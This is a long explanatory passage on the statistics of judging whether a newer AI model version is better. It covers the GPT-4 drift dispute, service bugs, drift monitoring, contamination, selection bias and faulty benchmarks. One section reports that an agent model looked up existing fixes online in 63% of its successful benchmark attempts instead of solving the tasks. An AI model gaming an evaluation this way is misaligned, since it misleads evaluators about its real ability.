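Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) object in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study found a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. A model's capability is what it can do, and its behaviour is what it does in response to a particular prompt. They argue that a model gets its capabilities from pre-training, which companies don't repeat because it is so expensive. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and mostly changes behaviour.

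Narayanan and Kapoor's main criticism was that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% on such a test, and one that never does scores 0%, even if neither works out whether the number is prime. So they tested the same versions on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always guessed that it was composite. They concluded that all the versions were equally bad at the task.

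They also criticised the programming test. The June version had put its code inside the marks that chat windows use to format code. Chen and colleagues had sent the whole answer to an automatic judge, which rejected it because of the marks.

By October 2023, the revised paper had new data on both points. With 500 composite numbers added to the 500 primes, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. This drop is much smaller than in the first draft but still far too large to be due to chance. If the scores on the primes were the same as in the first draft, the March version must have got about 70% of the composites right and the June version nearly all of them. Overall, the June version did no better than a coin flip, as the critics had said, but the March version clearly did better.

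The choice of composites probably explains much of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out every number with a factor below 30, so that a model couldn't identify a composite from its last digit, and this made their numbers harder. Even on easier ones, the March version sometimes gave an answer without support. It correctly divided 4,323 by 3 to get 1,441, but then reported a remainder and therefore labelled 4,323 prime.

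The prompt had asked for step-by-step reasoning, and much of the change was in how GPT-4 responded to that request. Its average answer shrank from 821 characters to about 4, which is enough for a "No" but not for any working. A second test in the revised paper separates the two effects. GPT-4 had to count the "happy" numbers in a short range. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits leads to 1.)

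| Prompt | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Without a request for step-by-step reasoning | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| With the request | 83.6% | 35.2% |

Without the request, the June version did slightly better than the March version, but it lost almost all of the benefit that the request had brought in March. This fits a change of behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the ability survived, because later training can also remove abilities, as the experiments with reinforcement learning showed. Finding another prompt that brought the June version back to about 84% would show that the ability had survived.

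The programming result changed direction completely when Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code before testing:

| Version | Answer as written | Code only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

GPT-4 went from 26 to 35 correct programs out of 50. This rise has a p-value of about 0.01 by Wang's rule and 0.06 by the unpaired formula, which is fair evidence that its code improved. But the prompt asked for "the code only", and most of the new answers would have failed in software that ran them directly. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a change of behaviour can harm users as much as a loss of ability.

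Formatting helped the June version on another test in the revised paper, in which an agent searches Wikipedia to answer questions. GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In at least some cases, the March version had found the answer but not written it in the form the agent's software required. In another new test, GPT-4 had to put "yes" or "no" in square brackets. Its success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, largely because the June version capitalized the word.

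### The medical examination

In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on questions from the US medical licensing examination. They report that its accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, a drop of 4.2 points, but elsewhere they give the drop as 4.5 points. Between the two versions of GPT-4, 12.2% of the answers changed.

At most, about 4% of the questions went from wrong to right in the June version, and about 8% went from right to wrong. Both figures are lower if some answers changed from one wrong option to another. Even at these maximums, a fall of 4.2 points would be statistically significant on an exam of about 270 questions or more.

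The update may not account for all of the 12.2%, because two runs of the same version also differ. The researchers checked for this with GPT-3.5 by running each version twice on 1,506 opinion questions. Two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of the questions and two runs of the June version on 7.0%, while 27% of the answers changed from March to June, so most of that change came from the update. The same check on the medical questions would show how many of GPT-4's changed answers were due to ordinary variation between runs.

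### GPT-4 on 191 UK licensing questions

A later study found that GPT-4 had improved. In *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions*, Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues (2026) gave the model 191 practice questions for the UK medical licensing examination in June 2023 and again in December 2024. GPT-4 answered each question once with the five answer options and once without them, in a separate chat.

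| | June 2023 | December 2024 | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| With options | 168 | 179 | 0.027 |
| Without options | 130 | 156 | 1.00 |

The second p-value can't be right. McNemar's exact test gives 1.00 only if the numbers of questions gained and lost are equal or differ by one, and here they differ by 26.

We don't need the individual answers to see how strong the evidence must be. GPT-4 got 61 questions wrong in 2023, so it can't have gained more than 61. It got 35 wrong in 2024, so it can't have lost more than 35. There were therefore at most 96 discordant questions, and

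z = (G − L)/√(G + L) ≥ 26/√96 = 2.65

This corresponds to a p-value of at most about 0.01. With fewer discordant questions, z would be larger still.

The study's other results allow a better estimate. Baskaran and colleagues also report a p-value for each of five types of question, such as diagnosis and management. For each type, only one split of gained and lost questions matches both the scores and the p-value:

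| Type of question | Gained | Lost | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 4 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Investigation | 4 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Core knowledge | 7 | 3 | 0.34 |
| Management | 16 | 6 | 0.052 |
| Pharmacology | 9 | 3 | 0.146 |
| All | 40 | 14 | about 0.0005 |

The gain is significant when the five types are combined, but not for any one type alone. The paper's strongest result is the improvement without options, which it reports as not significant.

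The result is good evidence that the service did better on these questions, but weaker evidence that the model had become better at medicine. The researchers used the ChatGPT website with "GPT-4" selected, which doesn't show which dated version of the model was running. Web browsing was on and the questions were public, so GPT-4 could have found some answers online or seen them in training. A doctor also had to judge the answers GPT-4 wrote when it was given no options, so any change in the doctor's standards over time would affect the comparison.

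### Bugs and changed settings

Sometimes a service gets worse even though the model stays the same. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began reporting worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) says the problem at first looked like normal variation. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, one bug sent requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters into answers, and the third made the system choose worse output too often.

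The third bug was in the step that selects the most probable tokens, which sometimes dropped the most probable one. This depended on irrelevant details, such as which operations had run just before, so the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

Anthropic said its evaluations missed the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations. The decline was harder still to detect because one of the bugs affected only what the company called "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 between 5 August and 4 September (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*).

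Benchmarks are bad at detecting such a bug. Suppose it ruins 1% of answers and the model normally passes 70% of the questions. The score falls by only 0.7 points, which a single run of even MMLU-Pro can't reliably detect. But a programming agent may send 50 requests to finish one task. If the bug affects each request independently, about 40% of such tasks will include at least one bad response, and users may well notice.

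In spring 2026, Anthropic investigated another wave of complaints, this time about its programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the product:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to make the tool faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour. It fixed the bug on 10 April.
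- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

None of this affected people who used the models through the API, the interface for programmers. Tests run through the API would have shown nothing wrong, so an evaluator should test the product that people complain about.

Anthropic had tested the length limits for several weeks and found no decline. In a broader set of evaluations run later, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 dropped 3% on one evaluation. If that means 3 percentage points, reliably detecting a drop of that size takes about ten attempts at each of 500 tasks.

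Outsiders can sometimes detect that a model has changed without checking whether its answers are right. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that requests a single token and records the probabilities the model gave to the possible tokens. These probabilities can shift even when the visible answer doesn't. The researchers checked 189 model services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with publicly available weights. The method is cheap, but it can't show whether a change made the model better or worse, and it works only if the provider reveals the probabilities.

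### Why daily testing produces false alarms

Several public websites now test models every day. One of them, *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026), has about 105 everyday tasks, such as recognising images and extracting information. A complete run costs less than $50. In the second half of August 2026, the researchers found day-to-day changes that they considered meaningful, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 often swapped places at the top.

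Chance alone would produce much of this variation. If an unchanged model passes about 70% of 105 tasks, its scores on two days will typically differ by about 4.5 points, and a difference of up to about 9 points would not be significant. If three models were equally good, the leader would differ from the day before on about two days out of three.

One of the declines is better supported. In a trial run in late July, GPT-5.6 Sol's results seemed to get worse within days, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model. The announcement is independent evidence, which another day's score on the same small test could not provide.

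Regular variation within the week is another complication. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) reports that one fixed snapshot of GPT-4o did better on a physics task on some days and at some hours than at others, while its weekly averages hardly changed. The study tested one model on one task. Anthropic says, in a statement Willison quotes in *Anthropic*, that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Even so, it takes no extra effort to compare Monday morning with Monday morning, or one whole week with another.

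The larger problem is that running many tests makes a false alarm more likely, as it does when a tester compares two versions on many benchmarks at once. If a model has not changed and a tracker compares its score each day with a known baseline at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

Repeating a standard test as results accumulate makes false alarms more likely. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated six equally good models answering 2,000 questions and checked the results 200 times along the way. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly declared a difference in 30% to 51% of runs, but in less than 4% when there was a single planned check. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) repeated a test at the 5% level after every new observation, which the paper describes as common industry practice, and got false alarms on 75% of the data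 streams in which nothing had changed.

### A test that allows daily checks

One remedy is an anytime-valid test, which keeps the total risk of a false alarm below 5% however often the evaluator checks the results. In the simulation with six models, such a test was wrong in 1.6% of runs.

It works like a series of fair bets. Suppose that a model's normal pass rate is 70%, and that a tracker gives it 50 tasks a day, drawn at random from a large pool. The evaluator wants to know if the rate falls to 60%. The bet starts with a stake of 1, and each attempt changes it:

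1. After a right answer, multiply the stake by 0.60/0.70, or 0.857.
2. After a wrong answer, multiply it by 0.40/0.30, or 1.333.
3. Raise the alarm if the stake ever reaches 20.

If the model hasn't changed, the average multiplier is 0.7 × 0.857 + 0.3 × 1.333 = 1, so the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the pass rate is 60% from the start, the alarm comes after about 140 attempts on average, or roughly three days.

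The simple version is slow to detect a decline that begins late, because after months without a change the stake has shrunk almost to nothing and takes a long time to recover. The evaluator can instead reset the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This version will eventually give a false alarm, so the evaluator chooses how rare false alarms should be. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of monitoring as a balance between false alarms and delay in detecting a decline.

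For false alarms to be at least a year apart on average, the threshold must be 18,250, the number of attempts in a year. A fall from 70% to 60% then takes about nine days to detect. A fall to 65% takes around six weeks, because the test is designed for a larger decline. The baseline also has to be accurate. If the normal pass rate is really 68% rather than 70%, the bets are slightly favourable from the start, so false alarms become more frequent.

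Even a reliable alarm doesn't identify what changed. If a second language model judges the answers, a fall in the score may come from an update to the judge rather than to the product. Li proposes having the judge regularly re-mark a fixed set of old answers, and comparing its marks with human ones. The product can't affect these answers, so a change in their marks suggests that the judge has changed. When Li replaced one judge model with a newer one, this method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When the judge was given stricter instructions, which also lowered the product's scores, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs.

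## When does a real gain in score fail to show a gain in ability?

Suppose the newer version gets 170 of the 200 questions right and the older one gets 140. If the two were equally good, a gap that large would appear in fewer than one in a thousand tests. But a p-value accounts only for chance. The questions may have been in the newer version's training data, or the developer may have chosen that version because it happened to do well on them. The tester may have given it more time or better tools. Some questions may also have wrong answer keys, which can hide a real improvement or create a false one.

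### Contamination

Contamination is a particular problem when comparing versions, because the newer one usually has more recent training data. A benchmark that came out after the older version's training can be widely available online by the time the developer trains its successor. If the newer version had memorised the answers to 27 of the 200 questions and were no better at the rest, it would average about 148 correct answers, the score in the original example.

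The most direct check is to write new questions of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a set of grade-school word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k, and kept them private. People solved an average of 4.4 of the new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 from GSM8k, so the two sets were about equally hard. Models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets.

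Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to lose more points, which suggests partial memorisation. But the correlation was only 0.36, and there were clear exceptions. Math-Shepherd, a 7-billion-parameter model, lost 7 points although it didn't assign the text an especially high probability. The researchers suspect that its reward training leaked information about the solutions.

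When comparing versions, whether the gap between their scores shrinks matters more than how far each score falls. This table shows how much four successor models gained on both sets, calculated from the paper's results.

| Older and newer version | Gain on GSM8k (points) | Gain on GSM1k (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Phi-1.5 and Phi-2 | 24.2 | 23.0 |
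| Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B | 36.1 | 33.2 |

GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4 Turbo was the same on problems that neither model could have seen, and by Wang's rule it was about four standard errors on each set. Its lead over the original GPT-4 shrank by 1.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the change may be due to chance. Both Phi models did 5 or 6 points worse on the new problems. Their GSM8k scores were therefore too high by similar amounts, so the gain from one model to the next was nearly all real.

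A year later, there were signs of larger effects on a more popular test. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. Because one year's competition can be harder than another's, they used human contestants' results to work out which 2024 score corresponded to each 2025 score. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 problems than this predicted, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, scored about 40 points higher. The discrepancies were much smaller on HMMT, a less famous competition.

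This is good evidence of contamination, but it is weaker than the number of affected models suggests, because they all took the same 30 problems each year. If the 2024 problems happened to suit language models better than they suited teenagers, many models would have scored above the prediction together. That can't easily explain QwQ's 40 points, though. New competitions aren't entirely free of contamination either, since Balunovic and colleagues found that problems similar to 8 of the 30 in AIME 2025 were already online.

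Another check is whether a model can recite the test. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 questioned a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task in that benchmark, for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the programmers' original fix or exact details of the task description. Gemini did so for one task after getting only its ID number. The models must have seen some of the tasks in training, but this check doesn't measure how much that raised their scores.

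Agents with internet access can also find the answers during the test. In 2026, Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, checked how Opus 4.8 Max had solved tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. When the company hid the projects' later history and restricted internet access, the scores fell:

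| Model | Normal conditions | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Opus could evidently have solved most of the tasks whose fixes it looked up. Those tasks accounted for about 55 of its 87 points, but its score fell by only 14 points without lookups. Some of that drop may come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation. The gap between the two models grew from 12 to 19 points without lookups, so looking up answers had hidden part of the difference between them.

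### When a fresh test is harder for every model

A lower score on fresh questions does not by itself prove contamination. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used for almost a decade to compare object-recognition programs. They copied the original procedure as closely as they could, but accuracy on the new sets fell by 11 to 14 points for ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10.

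They considered three explanations. One was chance, but with 10,000 new images for ImageNet, chance could account for only about a point. Another was that years of tuning had adapted the models to the old test images. If so, the later models should have lost the most, because their developers had built on the most rounds of tuning, but they lost less. On ImageNet, each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. For example, ResNet-152's lead over the older AlexNet grew from 21.8 to 23.0 points. On CIFAR-10, each extra point came with about 1.7.

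That left the third explanation, that the new images were slightly harder. When the researchers used only the easiest images they had collected, the models' scores almost exactly matched their original ImageNet scores. So the old scores overstated how well the models would do on new images, but the progress from model to model was real, and the ranking hardly changed.

It's not clear how far this carries over to language models. The image programs learned from a separate training set, so the result is reassuring about tuning towards a test but provides little evidence about memorising one. Language models learn from text collected from the web, so a newer version may have seen answers that the older one did not. The best check is to give both versions fresh questions. If both scores fall by the same amount, the new questions are probably harder. If the newer version's score falls further,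 and the difference is bigger than chance would produce, its original lead was probably inflated.

### The best of ten equally good candidates

Developers often train several candidates for a release and use benchmarks to choose among them. The winner's published score will then be too high on average, even if nobody makes a mistake.

Suppose the older version has a pass rate of 70%, and the developer trains ten candidates that are no better or worse on any question. Each candidate attempts the 200 questions once.

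1. The standard error of a single score is 3.2 points. Under the model behind Wang's rule, half of the variance is question noise, which all the candidates share.
2. The other half is answer noise, which is separate for each candidate. Its standard error is 3.2/√2, or 2.3 points.
3. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best candidate therefore scores about 1.54 × 2.3 = 3.5 points too high.

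On 200 questions, 3.5 percentage points is seven correct answers. If the older version averages 140, the best candidate will average 147, so selection alone could account for almost all of the gap between 140 and 148.

Selection also makes false positives more common. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, give a general formula for the chance that the best of k equally good candidates appears at least z standard errors ahead of a competitor. Under the assumptions above, it becomes

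P = E[1 − Φ(√2 z + X)ᵏ]

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x, X is the older version's luck in standard deviations, and E means the average over that luck. The kth power is the chance that all k candidates stay below the threshold. With z at 1.96, the probability is 2.5% for one candidate, 14% for ten and 24% for 27.

Choosing the highest-scoring candidate gains less when the candidates' scores are more alike. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 related candidates raise the lead needed for significance as much as 5 to 19 unrelated candidates would, depending on how similar the related ones are.

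Outsiders usually don't know how many candidates a developer tried or how similar they were, so the paper calculates how many there could have been with a published lead still remaining significant. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the researchers examined 394 leads of one model over the next. In 391 cases, the lead wasn't significant even if the developer had tried only one candidate. Another lead would not be significant if the developer had tried three. The top model's lead, at 2.6 standard errors, would remain significant with 27 candidates only if their scores were closely correlated.

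A developer can remove much of the bias by running the winning candidate again and publishing only the second result. In the example, the winner's score would return to about 140. If the candidates do well on different questions, the choice of questions may also have favored the winner by chance, so the second run needs new ones. When the candidates really differ in ability, choosing between them is useful, and only part of the winner's lead is luck.

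### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and the reply

The best-known dispute about selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rate each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test many private variants there and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

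To measure the advantage of submitting several variants, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two variants of a larger model got 1059 and 1097. The paper gives inconsistent estimates of how much a company could gain from more variants. Its summary of a simulation gives about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20.

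LMArena disputed these figures in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ in strength, and that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily. In LMArena's analysis, testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the advantage disappears as new votes come in. LMArena also points out that the two ratings of the identical models have overlapping confidence intervals.

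The operators are right that the two ratings are compatible, but that doesn't answer the criticism, because picking the highest of several ratings inflates the score through this same noise. Each rating had a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical entries would be rated roughly 20 points too high. Willison made a similar complaint about the site's first reply, which he thought skipped the central point that companies could test dozens of models and publish the highest score.

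New votes solve the problem of luck if the site collects enough of them after a company chooses which model to release, just as running the winning candidate again would. LMArena promised to label a score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel.

New votes can't show whether a company has tuned its model to please Chatbot Arena's visitors. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts in the style of the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the result may not apply to the real site. But it still illustrates how tuning can produce a gain that holds up on new questions of the same kind (claim 3) without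 much gain in general ability (claim 4). Evaluators can check for this with a different kind of test.

A high score may also belong to a different version of the model than the one released. When Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second, users found it worse than its rank suggested. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, this may be because Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality", which differed slightly from the public one.

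### Different conditions for the old and new versions

A developer usually tests a new model with its latest software and copies the old model's score from an earlier report. The two scores can then differ because the prompt, tools, time limit or grader changed.

Reasoning effort alone can reverse a comparison. In OpenAI's table of benchmark results, o3-mini scores 67.6% on GPQA at low effort, 74.9% at medium and 77.2% at high. The earlier o1 scores 75.7%, so o3-mini looks slightly better at high effort and clearly worse at low. The higher score is real for anyone willing to wait and pay for it, but the same increase in effort might have helped the old version too.

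Prompts can matter even more, especially when software looks for the answer in a particular format. Zhang and colleagues tested every model with each of two sets of worked examples before the question. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL scored 18.7% on GSM8k with one set and 76.0% with the other. The standard grading counted correct answers as wrong if they didn't follow the format of the examples, which probably explains most of the difference.

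Two testers may also use different questions under the same benchmark name. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of technical problems. If a model passed 70% of those 477 tasks and would have failed the other 23, its score on the full set would be 66.8%. Epoch AI uses 484 tasks for the scores on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It also substantially upgraded its testing software in February 2026, so its scores from before and after that date are not directly comparable.

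The same happened with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons why OpenAI's results differed from Epoch's own. OpenAI may have used better software or more computing time, and it may have tested on an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the later 290. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) notes that OpenAI also paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Outsiders can't rule out that the company trained on those problems, though its access doesn't show that it did.

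An agent's score depends partly on the computing resources it is given. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in which only those resources changed. Scores differed by 6 points between the most and least generous set-ups (p < 0.01), which is more than the gap between many neighbouring models on leaderboards. This effect is distinct from the small numerical differences between graphics chips, because an agent that runs out of memory can't finish the task.

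Across the six set-ups, extra resources mainly prevented crashes up to about three times the benchmark's specified amount, according to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026). The share of failures due to infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, while the score rose by no more than chance could explain. Beyond that level, the extra resources let agents solve tasks they couldn't have solved before. Raising the limits a little therefore fixes a fault in the test, but raising them a lot makes the test easier. The benchmark's builders seem to have accepted this, as Marten thanks Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's study, in *Terminal-Bench 4.0* for devising a way to calibrate the resources.

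If the older version is still available, the tester can run it again under the conditions used for the new version. If its score rises to match the new version's, the new version's advantage came from the conditions.

### Faulty questions

Errors in the answer key usually hide some of a model's progress. If every correct answer is marked wrong on a share f of the questions, a version that can solve a share t of the benchmark's problems will score only (1 − f) × t. With 16% faulty questions, a rise in ability from 80% to 90% appears as a rise in score from 67% to 76%, and even a perfect version scores only 84%.

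The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. To find out why, OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks, which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. It found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, mostly in the tests that decide whether a solution works. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

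That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If honest solutions always failed on them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the leading models had almost reached it.

Contamination also raises scores more when tasks are faulty, because remembering an unstated function name is easier than guessing it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which wasn't in the description, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, those 31 are worth 6 points, as much as the rise over the previous six months. OpenAI concluded that further gains would increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model had seen, and stopped reporting the scores.

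The company recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but soon changed its mind. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in that benchmark are also broken. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task were impossible to pass, no model could score above about 70%, so models must have been passing some of them. One reason is that some faults make tasks easier. Human reviewers found that the tests for 9.4% of the tasks checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. Models may also have looked up the fixes, as Cursor found. Much of the rise is surely real progress, but nobody can tell how much from the score alone.

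Other builders have corrected their benchmarks and kept using them. Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1 in May with changes to the 28 faulty tasks. Several tasks that no agent had ever solved proved solvable, and none remained unsolved after the changes. In June, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the original problems. According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), every model's score rose but the rankings stayed broadly the same.

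As with the rebuilt ImageNet test, the faults had distorted every model's score much more than the ranking. If a comparison uses the old version's score from before the correction and the new version's score from after it, the new version wrongly gets credit for the repairs to the benchmark.

### Saturated benchmarks

Even on a test without faults, progress can be hard to see when scores are near 100%. In OpenAI's table, o1 looks no better than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o on MGSM, a multilingual set of grade-school math problems, where it scores 89.3% against 90.3%. But on GPQA, o1 is almost 30 points ahead, at 75.7% against 46.0%.

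Harder tests postpone the problem, but lately they haven't postponed it for long. Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, dates from July 2025. By June 2026, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, had scored 88% on the corrected version, according to Digital Applied.

The corrected set has 43 problems and Fable 5 failed about five of them, which leaves little room for comparing the best versions. If a successor had solved all 43, McNemar's test would have given a p-value of 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold. So with one attempt at each problem, no new version could have shown a significant improvement over Fable 5, however much better it was at mathematics.

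## Can several benchmarks or versions settle what one comparison cannot?

A single benchmark may be too small or too easy to show that a new version is better. But developers usually report many benchmarks at once, and most models belong to a series that goes back years. Combining these results can turn weak evidence into strong evidence. More comparisons also make it more likely that some will show an improvement by chance.

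### One false positive in twenty

Suppose the new version is exactly as good as the old one on 20 benchmarks, and an evaluator tests each gap at the 5% level. On average, one of the 20 gaps will be significant. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant gap is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the chance of at least one significant gain is about 40%.

Holm's method, which the statistician Sture Holm published in 1979, keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less. With m benchmarks, it works like this:

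1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m. If it is no larger than that, the gap is significant.
3. Compare the next with 0.05/(m − 1), the one after that with 0.05/(m − 2), and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That gap and all the remaining ones are not significant.

We can try this on the seven gaps between GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024 and GPT-4o of May. For the p-values below, we assume five attempts per question on HumanEval and GPQA-Diamond and one on the other full benchmarks. We also count DROP as only 1,000 independent questions and MGSM as only 700, because their questions come in groups.

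| Benchmark | Gap (points) | p-value | Holm's threshold | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | +14.8 | below 0.0001 | 0.007 | yes |
| MATH | +3.2 | below 0.0001 | 0.008 | yes |
| DROP | −2.3 | 0.04 | 0.010 | no |
| HumanEval | +2.8 | 0.05 | 0.013 | no |
| MMLU | +0.5 | 0.08 | 0.017 | no |
| GPQA-Diamond | +0.6 | 0.8 | 0.025 | no |
| MGSM | +0.3 | 0.8 | 0.050 | no |

The gains on SimpleQA and MATH remain clearly significant after the correction. The loss on DROP would have been significant if it were the only result tested, but it is not significant as one of seven. The correction is for people who look through a table for whatever stands out, so someone who decided beforehand to look only at DROP could use the ordinary 5% level.

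### Eight small gains

Holm's method can also be too conservative, because it tests whether any single gap is convincing and does not take into account whether the gaps all point the same way. Suppose two versions each run once on eight 500-question benchmarks and score about 70% on each. The standard error of each gap is then 2.05 points by Wang's rule.

| Benchmark | Gap (points) | z | p-value |
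|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4.6 | 2.24 | 0.02 |
| B | +3.4 | 1.66 | 0.10 |
| C | +2.8 | 1.37 | 0.17 |
| D | +2.4 | 1.17 | 0.24 |
| E | +1.8 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| F | +1.6 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| G | +0.8 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| H | −0.6 | −0.29 | 0.77 |

The smallest p-value is well above Holm's first threshold of 0.05/8, or 0.006, so none of the gaps is significant. But if the versions were equally good, we would expect about as many losses as gains. To combine the results, we add up the z-scores and divide by the square root of their number:

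pooled z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)/√m

The sum is 8.2, so the pooled z is 8.2/√8 = 2.9, with a p-value of about 0.004. This is good evidence that the new version is better on average across these benchmarks, by about 2 points, but we can't tell which ones it improved on.

The pooled z must include losses as well as gains, and the benchmarks should be chosen before anyone sees the results. If a developer tested two equally good versions on 16 benchmarks and published only the eight results most favorable to the new version, the pooled z for those eight would average about 2.1.

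### Correlated benchmarks

These calculations assume that the error in the gap measured on one benchmark is unrelated to the error on another. This can be true even though models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. The errors will be related if, for example, two benchmarks share questions or a server fault affects several tests on the same day.

With 20 benchmarks each tested at the 5% level and no real change, the expected number of false positives is one even if the errors are correlated, but correlated false positives tend to occur together. In the extreme case of 20 copies of one test, either all are significant or none is, so the chance of any false positive is 5%, compared with 64% for independent tests. Holm's method still works with correlated tests but is stricter than necessary.

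The pooled z has the opposite problem and exaggerates the evidence. If the average correlation between the errors is r, the correct formula is

pooled z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)/√(m + m(m − 1)r)

With r = 0.2, the pooled z for the eight benchmarks falls from 2.9 to 1.9, which is just short of significance.

The shared influence can also be a real improvement. If a new version follows answer formats more carefully, it may gain a little on every benchmark that has a strict format. The pooled z will rightly be high, but the gains are evidence of one improvement, not eight.

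### Five gains of two points

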